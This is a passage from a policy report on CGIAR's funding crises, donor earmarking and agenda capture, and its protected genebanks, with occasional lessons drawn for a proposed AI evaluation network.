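| Capacity sharing | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| All 13 programmes | 288.7 | 219.6 | 176.9 | 229.1 |

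In its first budget for 2026, CGIAR planned to cut breeding's funding by 40 per cent from its 2025 level. To share out its untied money, CGIAR first counted the Window 2 money that each programme already had, then topped up the genebanks to a fixed sum and three supporting programmes to a minimum (CGIAR, 2025). It divided the rest according to how much each remaining programme was projected to achieve by 2040, but guaranteed every programme at least 60 per cent of its 2025 funding to prevent sudden collapses. Breeding and the livestock and fish programme both received exactly 60 per cent. Breeding's large cut is odd, since improved crop varieties account for most of the benefits that economists have been able to measure.

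By April, funding for breeding was almost back to its 2025 level, but more of it was earmarked. Breeding's earmarked funding had risen from $20.7 million in 2025 to $26.3 million, while its untied funding had fallen from $15.2 million to $9 million. Across all CGIAR programmes, $46 million of the $52 million gained between the first 2026 budget and April was earmarked. Untied funding for programmes, at $90 million, was still slightly lower than in 2025. Under CGIAR's rules, a programme that receives unexpected Window 2 money also keeps its planned share of Window 1, so managers cannot move that share to a programme that is short of money. Funding for sustainable farming was still 26 per cent below its 2025 level, while funding for capacity sharing had more than tripled.

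The forecasts were wrong in both directions. In 2025 the programmes got 24 per cent less than first budgeted. For 2026 they now expect 29 per cent more, which is $40 million above even the surge scenario. Underestimating income does less damage than overestimating it, and CGIAR had prepared for an underestimate by asking each programme to list its priorities at three levels of funding. Even so, managers can't make firm plans for a third year when the forecasts for the previous two were off by roughly a quarter or more.

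CGIAR now looks very unlikely to reach its goal of $2 billion a year, which would have required income to grow by about 12 per cent a year from 2024. It was aiming for $4 billion in total from 2025 to 2027, starting with $370 million of pooled money and $780 million from Window 3 and bilateral grants in 2025. Its joint spending in 2025 was more than $100 million below the $370 million of pooled money it had planned. For 2027, it has projected no growth in new pooled money over the first 2026 budget.

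### Why the money fell

Most government donors pay for CGIAR from their aid budgets. *Agrifood science in transition*, from CGIAR's food policy centre, IFPRI, reports a 7.1 per cent fall in aid between 2023 and 2024 and a projected further fall of 7.9 per cent in 2025. Together these come to about 14 per cent, less than half the fall in new pooled contributions. Either the projection was too mild or funding for agricultural research fell more than aid in general, and both are plausible.

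The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. It also formally withdrew from CGIAR's governance, according to CGIAR's *Meeting Summary 22nd System Council Meeting* (2025). CGIAR's head of donor relations told the meeting to expect cuts in 2025 and probably deeper ones in 2026, especially after the US withdrawal.

It is hard to say how much of the loss was American, because the budgets list promises by currency and firmness, not by donor. Commitments and pledges in dollars fell from $117 million for 2025 to $54 million for 2026. Those in other currencies fell from $156 million to $116 million, and prospective money fell from $54 million to $13 million. Part of this is timing, since the Netherlands and the Gates Foundation had paid $30.6 million for 2026 in advance. But commitments and pledges in dollars and in other currencies each fell by more than that, so the Americans were not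 the only ones giving less. The larger fall in dollars is consistent with a big American loss but doesn't prove one, because the Gates Foundation and others also give in dollars. CGIAR recorded an American representative back among the Council's voting members in June 2026, but that doesn't show that the money has returned.

At the June 2025 meeting, Council members said some funders were withholding money until CGIAR had working systems for audit, ethics and risk. One member wanted official assurance on these matters before paying, and warned that only centres that accepted shared oversight would be eligible for its money. By June 2026 CGIAR had most of these systems in place, which may have helped its income recover. A new AI network would probably face similar demands, and it should expect to pay for auditors before it has many results.

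Year-by-year pledging makes CGIAR's income even less stable. When CGIAR drew up the 2026 budget, it had received only 14 per cent of the baseline. According to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025), Switzerland committed $15.5 million for 2025 at the December 2025 Council meeting, with about three weeks of the year left. It is hard to hire scientists with money that arrives so late in the year it is meant to fund.

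Exchange rates are a smaller risk. More than half of the promises for 2026 were in currencies other than the dollar. If the dollar rose by 10 per cent before donors paid, CGIAR would lose about $11 million, but its currency discount allows for less than $5 million. The dollar fell against the euro during 2025, so exchange rates probably don't explain that year's shortfall.

### What the cuts did

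CGIAR set its central organisation's 2026 budget a quarter below the first 2025 budget. Staff costs fell by 18 per cent, and the chief scientist's office lost about half its budget after several people left. The service that supports CGIAR's independent advisers and evaluators cut its plans for 2026 and 2027 by 28 per cent, partly by doing fewer studies of what the research had achieved. Doing fewer of these studies may lose CGIAR more money than it saves, because donors who are deciding whether to keep funding it want this kind of evidence.

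The programmes also narrowed their ambitions. They had aimed for results in more than 100 countries, but by December 2025 they were giving priority to 57. Centres had proposed more than $400 million of work for 2026, but the budget for it was only $177 million. Much of the proposed work was presumably worthwhile, but cutting it back wasn't necessarily harmful, and Council members had already been asking for sharper priorities.

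Centres have some protection because most of their income comes from outside the pooled windows, but they are still under strain. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, two centres that share a board and form one of the larger groups, had $177 million in revenue in 2025 and carried out $188 million of work, according to Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT's *Finances*. That left a gap of $11 million and reserves of $38 million, which it put at about 86 days of cover. If reserves had to fill the same gap every year, they would run out in three to four years. They would run out much sooner if the Alliance lost a large donor.

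In *EMD Update*, Elouafi (2026), CGIAR's executive managing director, told the Council that CGIAR had delivered 91 per cent of its portfolio in 2025 despite the shortfall. This is management's own figure, and it is less impressive if it was measured against the 2025 plans that programmes had already cut back in June.

Restoring money in April does not fully undo a cut announced in December, because breeders who have missed a planting season cannot get it back. An AI network would be even more vulnerable to such a gap. A good evaluator it laid off in December might well be working for a frontier laboratory by April, and developers would have released several models that nobody in the network had tested.

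### What might steady the income

CGIAR has a reserve for the Trust Fund, called the Liquidity and Stabilization Fund. On average, it uses about 80 per cent of this reserve to keep research going in the first months of the year, before donors have paid. The reserve can also make up for missing contributions, but CGIAR normally limits this to $10 million a year and keeps at least $10 million in the account. The programmes' shortfall in 2025 was $69 million. If pooled income drops by more than a fifth, the Board can ask the Council to use more of the reserve, but its balance fell from $124 million at the start of 2024 to a forecast $37.5 million at the end of 2025, below the target of $50 million.

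Most of that decline came in 2024, when CGIAR paid out $56 million more from Window 1 than the fund took in. The balance was then far above its target, so spending some of it was defensible, but the $56 million would have covered most of the next year's shortfall. The $50 million target was probably too low, because CGIAR could lose more than that in six months.

Longer pledges would help more. In June 2025, Council members asked for incentives to make multi-year commitments to Window 1. Norway committed 264 million kroner (about $26 million) for 2026 to 2028, but each year's share is only about 4 per cent of the new pooled money in the first 2026 budget. If the ten largest donors made similar pledges that ended in different years, CGIAR would know most of its income well in advance. Many governments find this difficult because their parliaments approve the money annually, and a new government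 can break its predecessor's promise.

CGIAR has tried to make pooled funding more attractive in other ways. In April 2025 it set up a working group to clarify the rules of the windows and share central costs more fairly. If the charge on earmarked grants covered their full share of those costs, Window 1 donors would no longer subsidise other donors. But some donors might then give less, or look for a research institute with lower overheads.

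Council members also want more money from countries such as Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, whose economies and research budgets have grown a great deal since the current group of donors formed. This seems fair and would reduce reliance on a few Western aid budgets. But several of these countries have strong research services and may prefer to contribute scientists or joint projects. China, for instance, raised the possibility of its researchers joining CGIAR programmes with their own funding.

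A second working group looked for sources of income outside aid, with a target of $100 million. CGIAR's *Final Report Working Group on Innovative Finance Modalities* (2025) recommended three. The most immediate is a carbon deal between Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, in which CGIAR would check the quality of 13 million credits, each for one tonne of emissions. CGIAR hoped to earn $1 to $3 a tonne, or $13 million to $39 million in total, although negotiations were still going on. The money would help, but a single deal does not provide income every year.

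The working group also proposed an endowment, a permanently invested sum whose returns CGIAR could spend. It gave the expected return as 2 to 3 per cent a year in one place and 3 to 4 per cent in another. At 3 per cent, CGIAR would need $3.3 billion, more than three times its annual income, to produce $100 million a year. CGIAR would also seek gifts from donor-advised funds, which are accounts that wealthy Americans and others use for charitable giving. These funds gave about $55 billion in the United States in 2023, but CGIAR would be competing with every other charity for that money.

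The third proposal is CGIAR Impact Ventures, a commercial arm that would license innovations, sell advice to investors and put the profits into public research. It might work for software or consultancy but is a worse fit for seed, which spread so widely partly because it was free. Some Council members had already warned against profit-driven approaches. An AI network would face a more serious conflict between profit and public purpose if it sold testing services to the developers whose models it was supposed to judge.

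CGIAR is still seeking new money. Zandstra (2026), in *Update on Funding, Donor Relations, and Business Development*, listed new philanthropic partners, donors from emerging markets and Impact Ventures among the main parts of CGIAR's strategy. But CGIAR had conceded in its 2026 budget that winning new donors is slow and that most of their money goes to work outside the shared programmes. A planned project with the Green Climate Fund, an international fund for climate work in developing countries, has a budget of about $40 million for land management and farming in Côte d'Ivoire. CGIAR cannot use that money to replace untied funding for breeding. Elouafi still described long-term funding as the biggest structural risk when the Council met in June 2026.

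Payment in advance directly addresses the problem of broken funding promises. The $30.6 million from the Netherlands and the Gates Foundation was the only money in the first 2026 budget that CGIAR described as assured. A new AI network would have more bargaining power at its founding than CGIAR has now, and it could ask its first members to pay two or three years' contributions in advance, before it hired anyone. It would start smaller, but its evaluators could count on still being employed when the next models came out.

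## How donors have shaped CGIAR's research agenda

Most of the money that CGIAR's programmes have regained in 2026 came with conditions. Donors who pay for particular projects partly decide what CGIAR studies, and critics have long complained that this gives donors control of the agenda. That complaint could be made about any research body, since they all have to attract funding, and it is hard to prove.

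Agenda capture occurs when an organization puts its funders' wishes over the needs of the people it serves. Proving it requires evidence that the research changes when the funders' wishes change, and that these changes move it away from what recipients need or from the work with the best measured returns. If a donor insists on cassava research and African farmers need better cassava, the donor has influenced the agenda but has not captured it.

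The effect of a donor's grant also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a centre plans to spend $20 million on cassava, and a donor offers it $5 million for fish farming that nobody had asked for. If cassava still gets its $20 million, cassava farmers lose little except some of the managers' attention. But if the donor cut an untied grant to fund the fish farming, cassava may be left with $15 million.

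### How untied money became earmarked money

For most of its first two decades, CGIAR had a fairly good defence against capture by donors. A panel of scientists, the Technical Advisory Committee, recommended how much each centre should receive. Donors could fund whichever centres they liked, but the World Bank let the others choose first and then filled the gaps, according to an institutional history, *The CGIAR at 40* (2018).

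This defence began to weaken in 1989, when donors decided to add forestry to CGIAR's work while the committee was still studying the question. A year later they rejected its advice on how to organise the research and chose two separate institutes. By then donors could clearly override the scientists, but this alone was not capture, because poor countries may well have needed the forestry research.

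After a funding crisis in 1993–94, the World Bank stopped filling gaps and began to match what other donors gave. Suppose the scientists want $10 million each for breeding and forestry, other donors give $4 million to breeding and $8 million to forestry, and the Bank has $8 million. If the Bank filled the gaps, each field would receive $10 million in total. If it matched the other donors, it would split its money in the same proportions as theirs, so breeding would receive $6.7 million in total and forestry $13.3 million.

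*The CGIAR at 31* (2003), by the World Bank's own evaluation department, criticised this change. It found that the restricted share of CGIAR's funding had risen from 36 per cent in 1992 to 57 per cent in 2001, mostly after 1998. In 2001 the Bank restricted none of its money, Canada restricted 31 per cent, Britain 95 per cent and the European Commission 96 per cent.

The overall share of earmarked funding matters because managers can use money that isn't earmarked to offset donors' choices. Suppose their plan gives breeding half of a $100 million budget, and all the earmarked money is for other work. If $36 million is earmarked, they can put $50 million of the remaining $64 million into breeding. If $57 million is earmarked, breeding can get at most $43 million, which is less than they planned.

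### The decline of productivity research

The same evaluation compared what the centres spent on different kinds of research between 1992 and 2001. Spending on productivity research, which is largely plant breeding, fell much faster than total spending. The last column below assumes a steady rate of change.

| Purpose | Change per year, after inflation | Change over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing productivity | −6.5% | about −45% |
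| Strengthening national programmes | −0.8% | about −7% |
| Saving biodiversity | +2.7% | about +27% |
| Improving policies and protecting the environment | +3.1% | about +32% |
| All CGIAR funding | −1.8% | about −15% |

The shift in spending away from breeding is the best evidence of capture in CGIAR's history. Breeding had the highest measured returns, and many national programmes considered it CGIAR's most valuable service to them. They ranked training second, and spending on it barely changed. The evaluators linked the shift partly to opinion in donor countries, where the Green Revolution had a poor reputation and environmental groups were gaining influence, especially after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. The people they consulted overwhelmingly agreed that restricted funding was distorting priorities.

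But the evaluators also gave reasons other than donors' preferences. Intensive farming had damaged soil and water, and they thought CGIAR was right to study the damage. National programmes in some countries, especially in Africa, were too weak to adapt new technology to local conditions, so donors asked the centres to do it. The evaluators also conceded that the money spent on policy and environmental research might not have gone to breeding otherwise.

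According to a World Bank summary, the Bank's management agreed that restricted funding had diverted some of the centres' work but thought it too sweeping to call CGIAR "less focused". Management said that several panels of outside experts had urged the move into natural resources and that the countries CGIAR served had supported it. A committee of the Bank's board added that some donor requirements, such as a priority on Africa, might match real needs.

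The evaluators' own survey gives some support to defenders of the broader agenda. Of those who answered, 38 per cent thought CGIAR should focus mainly on breeding and related work, and 55 per cent disagreed. About a third of the 235 people approached replied, and most were insiders, so the survey is weak evidence of what farmers or their governments wanted. It does show that many people who knew CGIAR well did not regard the broader agenda as a mistake.

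### The 2008 review and the reform of 2010

By 2007 the restricted share had reached 64 per cent. CGIAR had meanwhile adopted twenty research priorities drawn up by its scientific advisers, but the advisers had no money to reward centres for following these priorities, and CGIAR had no legal authority over the centres. A committee led by a British official looked at a few sample cases and found that donors' money did not match the priorities, leaving some of them unfunded.

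CGIAR's *Bringing Together the Best of Science and the Best of Development* (2008) presents an independent review of the whole system by a panel under Elizabeth McAllister, a former head of the World Bank's evaluation department. Her slides on the findings, hosted by the Graduate Institute (2019) in Geneva, describe a "quiet financial crisis" and micromanagement by donors. Restricted funding drew centres away from their strategic aims, raised their administrative costs and made them compete with one another. At four centres combined, the number of grants under $100,000 rose from 226 to 368 in about eight years.

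The panel's figures show that restricted funding rose from $175 million to $316 million between 1995 and 2007, after adjusting for inflation, while unrestricted funding fell from $302 million to $179 million. Total funding therefore grew by only $18 million. Donors seem mostly to have attached conditions to money they were already giving, although unrestricted funding might have fallen anyway as governments lost interest in agriculture.

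The panel wanted donors to return to unrestricted funding under a clear common strategy. The reform that followed in 2010 separated the people who did the research from those who paid for it. The centres formed a consortium with its own board, which was to write the strategy and propose joint programmes. Donors set up a common fund, and a council of funders approved the programmes and paid for them under performance contracts. One working group had wanted donors to appoint the consortium's board, but the centres, with the panel's support, won the right to appoint it themselves.

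Donors still had a lot of power under this arrangement. They had to endorse the strategy before the consortium could turn it into programmes, and their council appointed the scientific advisers, according to Rural 21, a magazine on rural development. They could also keep paying centres directly for their own projects.

The reform did not permanently restore untied funding. In April 2025 pooled funding was about a third of CGIAR's total, and Window 1 was about a third of that, according to CGIAR's *Inception Report Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (2025). So about 11 per cent of the money was untied, compared with 64 per cent in 1992. The comparison is rough, because a donor who supports a whole programme through Window 2 leaves its managers far more freedom than one who designs a project, but the fall is too large for differences in definition to explain.

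### Seats, weights and the earmarking cap

Donors also have formal power through the Council, which approves the budget for pooled money. To qualify for one of the fifteen regular funder seats, a donor needs a weighted average of $10 million a year over three years. CGIAR counts Window 1 money three times, Window 2 money twice, and Window 3 and bilateral money once. A donor can therefore qualify with about $3.33 million a year of untied money, $5 million for programmes or $10 million for its own projects.

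The weights let donors get a seat with less money if that money is untied, which is sensible. But a donor who gives nothing to the common pool can still get a seat, and can then help decide how CGIAR spends everyone else's untied contributions. The rule for temporary seats is stricter: it requires a pledge of at least three years and counts only money for Windows 1 and 2.

The working group considered requiring every funder on the Council to give some of its money through Window 1, and no longer counting project money. Its final proposals were milder. *Report Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (Mendes, 2025) recommended removing the limit on funder seats, raising the threshold in stages until 2030 and recalculating who qualifies every year. Project money would still count. It would also count towards the multi-year pledges that now have to be for pooled funds, a change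 that would weaken the incentive to pool.

Removing the limit could also dilute the votes of developing countries, which now have five regular seats to the funders' fifteen. If five more funders qualified and nothing else changed, the developing countries' share of regular seats would fall from a quarter to a fifth. The proposals did not give them more seats. The two Council members in the working group came from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank, and under its terms of reference the group was to propose incentives that would "align CGIAR's research strategies with donors' specific priorities". CGIAR's rules still limit regular funder seats to fifteen.

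After consulting donors, CGIAR reached a compromise that caps earmarking. Donors can tie at most half of their pooled money to any of about fifty "areas of work". A donor that wants to spend $10 million on one area of the breeding programme can tie $5 million to it and must leave the rest to the programme's managers or to CGIAR as a whole.

The cap doesn't require donors to give any untied money, since the second $5 million can stay within breeding. It also doesn't apply to Window 3 or bilateral grants, so a donor who dislikes it can pay a centre for a project instead. A stricter cap might drive more donors out of the pool, which is presumably why CGIAR settled for this one.

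The value of a Council seat to a donor is hard to measure. In March 2025, as the United States was cutting its aid, Hill, McNamara and colleagues at CGIAR's food policy centre published *A Good Global Investment for the United States* to persuade it to keep paying. They wrote that the American seat had secured representation of American interests in CGIAR's work, "including the countries it chooses to partner with". It is remarkable that CGIAR's own staff would advertise this, but they were arguing for funding and gave no example of a country that CGIAR chose or dropped at American request. Much of the paper is about benefits that America gets as a by-product, such as the CGIAR ancestry of about 60 per cent of its wheat, and these do not require CGIAR to change its research agenda.

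### The One CGIAR merger

In 2019 CGIAR began another reform, One CGIAR, to bring its separate centres under common governance. CGIAR (2023) listed the reform's aims as a sharper mission, closer integration of the centres, a new way of organising research and more pooled funding. The centres' boards stood to lose much of their independence.

IPES-Food, an international panel of experts on food systems, objected to the merger in an open letter in July 2020. It argued that the push to merge had come from some of the largest funders, notably the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the American and British governments. It also feared that the merger would worsen the imbalance of power between these funders and the countries the centres are supposed to serve.

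According to MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, a central board set research directions and the Council approved them. Funders had most of the votes on the Council, so there was good reason to worry that moving decisions from the centres' boards to the central organisation would give funders as a group more control over the research.

CGIAR argued that the centres could achieve more by merging and combining their resources, since food, land, water and climate problems cut across their separate fields. More pooled funding would also have reduced each donor's control over its own projects, but the merger could have given donors more power as a group. Whether that is better depends on how much the large funders agree with one another, because a centre may have more freedom with twenty donors who disagree than under a single united council.

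The idea of consolidation was also much older than One CGIAR and had support in the Global South. The World Bank's evaluators reported in 2003 that African countries as a group had asked for it, because dealing with sixteen separate centres took too much of their time and money. In the evaluators' survey, 79 per cent of respondents favoured consolidation. Members had nevertheless rejected two earlier plans for a central legal body, one of them from the centres themselves. These facts answer only part of IPES-Food's objection, because those who want fewer centres to deal with may not want funders to have more control over the centres.

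In February 2023 the boards of twelve centres approved an integration agreement, which also called for a review of the new governance arrangements that year. The centres never fully merged and are still separate legal entities. CGIAR began calling itself an "integrated partnership" and set up a new board under that name in October 2024. Since June 2026 the centres' chairs have held most of the seats on the central board. The plan to increase pooled funding was less successful, as the budgets for 2025 and 2026 show.

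### How strong the case for capture is

Donors have certainly changed what CGIAR studies. They overrode its scientists on forestry, left agreed priorities unfunded and paid for a broader agenda while breeding shrank. The evidence that this harmed the people CGIAR serves is weaker, partly because economists have measured the returns to breeding far more thoroughly than the returns to other research. The 2003 evaluators found that no one had properly assessed most of the work on policy and natural resources. *The CGIAR at 40* describes five later case studies of natural-resource research with respectable returns, though lower than those for crop improvement. If breeding does have higher returns, the shift gave up large returns, but a comparison with five selected projects can't show how large.

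Returns are also an incomplete guide to need. According to McAllister's slides, sub-Saharan Africa has received 41 per cent of CGIAR's investment since 1971, although returns there were lower than elsewhere. It would be wrong to describe a donor who insisted on spending in Africa as having captured the agenda, because that donor moved research towards some of the hungriest people, even though measured returns were higher elsewhere.

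Some accusations against donors also contradict each other. CGIAR's committee of non-governmental organisations broke off relations with it in 2002 over what the committee called a "corporate-led agenda". In 1998, an outside review had urged CGIAR to expand its work on biotechnology, and GRAIN complained in *The CGIAR's systemwide review* that the reviewers never discussed whether poorer countries would gain from it. The World Bank's evaluators, by contrast, reported that CGIAR spent only about $25 million on biotechnology, which experts thought too little, and that its leaders had avoided the subject for fear of controversy among members. Companies and sceptical voters may both have put pressure on CGIAR, but in different directions.

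The protections against capture have had mixed results. Independent scientists had real influence while the World Bank backed their recommendations with money, but much less afterwards. In a December 2001 survey by the World Bank's evaluators, 67 per cent of respondents said the advisory committee's role in setting priorities had declined. Developing countries have votes, and a determined one can influence decisions. When reviewers proposed moving the headquarters of a dryland crops centre from India to Africa in 2003, India's delegate objected passionately, and the headquarters stayed in India. But India is a large country and was defending an institute on its own soil. A small African country that shares a Council seat with four others has much less bargaining power.

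Earmarked money has also paid for work that poor farmers wanted. The Gates Foundation has generally funded individual projects rather than giving untied support, and it gave CGIAR $71 million this way in 2010. It was a major funder of drought-tolerant maize for Africa, which has spread widely in Uganda and Ethiopia. The foundation was a new donor, so much of its money probably added to CGIAR's funding, unlike the restricted grants that replaced untied ones between 1995 and 2007. It preferred projects because they linked its spending more directly to results, and it might well have given less if CGIAR had insisted on untied money.

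CGIAR's first plan for its 2026 budget cut breeding by 40 per cent, partly because of its own formula for sharing out untied funds. Most of the money that restored breeding's budget was earmarked. In the 1990s, by contrast, donors' restrictions coincided with a decline in breeding, the research with the best record. Managers can use untied money to follow the evidence, but they can also use it badly.

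Agenda capture therefore seems a fair description of part of the 1990s, though not of donor influence in general. A firmer judgement is difficult because CGIAR usually lists its priorities without ranking them, and almost any project can be said to fit one of twenty. Judging donor influence would be harder still in an AI evaluation network, which would have no harvest figures to show which tests had been worth paying for. The network could at least ask member countries to rank the harms they most want tested, and publish the ranking before any donor chose a project. Everyone could then see if a top-ranked harm, such as fraud in African languages, received no money three years running.

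## CGIAR's genebanks and their protected funding

CGIAR's genebanks have largely escaped the swings in funding and priorities that have affected its other research. A genebank stores seeds and living plant samples for breeders, including traditional varieties that farmers may no longer grow. When CGIAR cut its pooled budget for 2026, it did not cut the genebanks' $26.5 million, and an endowment pays for some of their work whatever donors decide in a given year. An AI evaluation network would want similar protection for its most basic work, but whether donors would agree depends on why they accepted the arrangement for seeds.

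### What the genebanks do each year

In its 2025 report on the collections, CGIAR counted 724,191 accessions at eleven centres. An accession is a distinct sample of one variety or wild population. IRRI has almost 128,000 accessions of rice and CIMMYT almost 123,000 of wheat, while the potato collection in Peru has about 5,000.

Seed kept cold and dry can stay alive for decades, but some of it dies every year. Staff therefore test a few seeds from each accession periodically to see how many sprout. If too few do or stocks run low, they sow some of the remaining seed and harvest more, a process called regeneration. At the latest count, 89 per cent of the accessions had enough healthy material to send out immediately.

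Regenerating too late can lose genes even if some of the seeds survive. Suppose a packet holds 1,000 seeds of a traditional barley, and 1 per cent of them carry a rare gene for disease resistance. If staff sow the packet while half the seeds are alive, 500 plants come up and the gene almost certainly survives. If they wait until only 5 per cent are alive, 50 plants come up, and there is about a 60 per cent chance that none has the gene. Later funding can't bring back a lost gene unless somebody else has kept a copy.

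Growers multiply potatoes, bananas and cassava from tubers, shoots or cuttings, so genebanks keep many of these crops as tiny plants in glass tubes and regularly move them to fresh growing medium. The plants die almost as soon as this work stops, according to CGIAR, whereas neglected seed can survive for many years. The centres are now freezing more of these crops at very low temperatures, which preserves them for much longer.

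According to the Crop Trust's *2025 Financial Statements*, even a brief disruption in funding can put material at risk of permanent loss. The Crop Trust runs the genebanks' endowment, so it has an interest in stressing this danger, but the claim is plainly right for banana plants kept in tubes. A year without funding would probably do little damage to well-dried wheat seed, though a decade without it could do a great deal.

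Genebanks also have to avoid spreading plant diseases. In 2024 the centres' health laboratories tested about 370,000 samples for genebanks and breeders and rejected 8 per cent of them. The rejection rate was nearly 12 per cent for material bound for storage, much of which had come straight from the field.

Between January 2007 and August 2025, the centres sent about 6.1 million samples, four-fifths of them to developing countries and economies in transition. Most were new lines from breeding programmes, but in recent years about 30 per cent have come from the genebanks. Universities and advanced research institutes received 46 per cent of the genebank samples sent outside CGIAR between 2019 and 2023, national programmes and genebanks received 34 per cent, and companies received 9 per cent.

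In an external review published by the Crop Trust (2025), consultants cite an estimate that one potato variety, Victoria, brought Uganda $1.04 billion over 25 years. About 72 per cent of the material used to breed it came from the genebank in Peru, which costs about $4 million a year to run. Breeders and farmers deserve much of the credit, and most accessions will never lead to such a valuable variety. But a tenth of the estimated gain would cover the genebank's running costs for 25 years.

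### The loss of Aleppo

CGIAR's centres send duplicates of most of their seed to another genebank and a further set to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic. The vault held about 1.39 million duplicates from around the world at the end of 2025. The host may not use the seed or open the boxes, so a centre can deposit a copy without giving up control of it.

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had its genebank in Aleppo, Syria, and lost access to it during the civil war. ICARDA had already sent duplicates to the Svalbard seed vault. In 2015 it made the first withdrawal from the vault, taking back some of the duplicates, and used them to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. It now offers 148,591 accessions, about a fifth of the CGIAR total.

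Without the duplicates, ICARDA would have had to search other genebanks for matching samples or collect again from farmers' fields. Some of the varieties would no longer have been growing there, and some of the fields were in a war zone.

After retrieving its seed from the vault, ICARDA still needed land, staff and several growing seasons to turn the small packets into a working collection. Svalbard also cannot store crops that genebanks have to keep as living plants. And the rescue depended on ICARDA having paid for copies in peacetime, when a manager short of money could easily have put off the expense.

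### Who controls the seed

Many of the samples came from farmers' fields in countries that would not have wanted a foreign institute to own them. In 1994 the centres signed agreements with the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, to hold their collections in trust for the international community. The centres could not claim ownership of the samples or seek patents on them.

Governments strengthened the arrangement in 2001 by adopting the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture. Eleven centres signed agreements with the Treaty's governing body in 2006. They must share their available accessions as soon as possible after a request, and every recipient accepts the same standard contract. A breeder in Nepal therefore doesn't have to negotiate separately with each country whose farmers grew an ancestor of the plant she wants.

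The contract also requires a company that sells a variety containing the material to pay 0.77 per cent of its sales to an international fund, but only if the company stops others from using the variety for further research and breeding, usually with a patent. Otherwise payment is voluntary, and very little money has arrived. Companies can also avoid the contract by working from published genetic sequences instead of ordering seed.

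Governments spent twelve years trying to improve these terms, and failed again at a meeting in Lima in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body*, 2025). The proposals would have revised the contract and extended the Treaty's shared system beyond its list of 64 crops. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025) reports that developing countries from several regions rejected the chair's last-minute compromise. It was written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that thought the text clearly favoured rich countries.

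Bhutan's National Biodiversity Centre lists the objections as a loss of national rights over seed, an advantage for large agribusinesses, and "biopiracy", or profiting from a country's plants without sharing the benefits. Seed World, a trade magazine, described the failure as the loss of a deal the world urgently needed. Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end* reports that governments put off the decision until their next session, a delay of at least two years. They have made more progress on genetic sequences. In October 2024 they agreed, under a separate biodiversity convention, to put into operation a system for sharing the benefits of using them.

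Access is therefore largely settled, but payment remains unresolved. Seed samples kept moving throughout the twelve years of talks, so the dispute has done less damage than its length suggests. The countries that supplied the seed have a fair complaint about payment, although developing countries also receive most of the samples.

An AI network could easily have the same argument. If Kenya supplied examples of real scams and a developer used the resulting test to improve a product, Kenyans might ask what they had gained. The network would be wise to agree the terms before collecting any examples, while no one has anything to lose.

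### A fixed allocation and an endowment

CGIAR's first budget for 2026 gave the genebanks the same $26.5 million as in 2025, while some research programmes lost 40 per cent. CGIAR's figures show that earmarked money for the genebanks was due to fall from $8.8 million to $6.5 million, so CGIAR kept the total level by raising their untied money from $17.7 million to $20 million. That was 24 per cent of all untied money for programmes, up from 19 per cent. If the genebanks had taken the average cut, they would have lost about $5 million.

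The genebanks probably needed a guaranteed sum because CGIAR doesn't know enough about what outsiders do with the samples to forecast their results the way it does for its research programmes. A formula that rewarded measurable results would have given the genebanks nothing. However, if prices rise by 3 per cent, the same $26.5 million buys about $800,000 less, and a future Council could reduce the sum.

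The Crop Trust's endowment does not depend on the Council. Seven states founded the Trust in 2004 to support crop collections. The Trust valued the endowment at $398 million at the end of 2025, after a return of 14.3 per cent that year. It may withdraw up to 4 per cent of the endowment's average value over the previous three years, and in 2025 it withdrew 3.31 per cent, or about $10 million.

Using a three-year average protects the genebanks from a bad year in the markets. In 2022 the fund fell from $339 million to $277 million, but withdrawals reached about $11 million, the highest in the decade.

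Donors can't take back their contributions either. By June 2026 the United States had paid in $81.5 million of the $302 million total, according to the Crop Trust (2026), and only Germany had given more. That money stayed in the fund when USAID closed and the United States withdrew from CGIAR's governance. At the 2025 payout rate, the American contribution provides about $2.7 million a year.

The endowment still covers only a small part of the genebanks' costs. About a third of what the Crop Trust withdrew from it in 2024 went to shared services, such as databases, and the Trust's own operations. CGIAR's genebanks received $5.3 million in long-term funding from the Trust that year. This is about a sixth of the total when combined with the $26.5 million of pooled money in 2025, and the share would be lower if other project grants were included.

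Genebanks that meet the Crop Trust's performance standards can qualify for a permanent funding agreement, meant to cover 80 to 90 per cent of their essential costs based on 2018 estimates. Costs have risen since, and genebanks told the reviewers they were unhappy with the widening gap between costs and funding. One genebank had qualified for an agreement, but the endowment was too small to support it.

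The Crop Trust wants its endowment to reach $625 million by 2030, which would provide $25 million a year at a 4 per cent withdrawal rate. To meet that target, the endowment would have to grow by more than 9 per cent a year after withdrawals. New contributions fell from $37.7 million in 2024 to $57,000 in 2025. The reviewers called the target challenging, which seems to understate the difficulty.

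### Whether AI tests could have the same protection

Donors could protect the genebanks partly because they knew roughly what it would cost. The pooled allocation is about $37 per accession per year, and collections grow slowly. Curators can also drop material of little use. CIMMYT decided to stop maintaining about 36,300 accessions, mostly barley from a breeding programme that had closed years earlier. It offered them to other organisations, but none accepted, and it will eventually throw them away if no one takes them.

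Donors can also check what they are paying for, since it's fairly easy to count how many accessions are alive, duplicated and ready to send. By the end of 2024, four of the centres' seed collections met the agreed performance targets, and CGIAR expected two more genebanks to meet them within one or two years. However, genebanks complained to the reviewers that the reporting needed for these checks was heavy and duplicated.

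Finally, breeders everywhere use the collections, including those in donor countries, which receive a fifth of the samples the centres send out. The Arctic seed vault at Svalbard probably helps with funding too, because it is much easier to explain to a finance minister than most agricultural research. The Crop Trust's partners described it as a "big selling point".

A shared set of AI tests would be harder to protect in this way. A genebank must share seed on request, but it can grow more, and the seed is just as useful to the next breeder. The same duty would ruin a secret test, because developers could train on it. An old barley may also become more valuable when a new disease appears, whereas a test that every new model passes is unlikely to regain its value. Such a test can still show that a later model has got worse.

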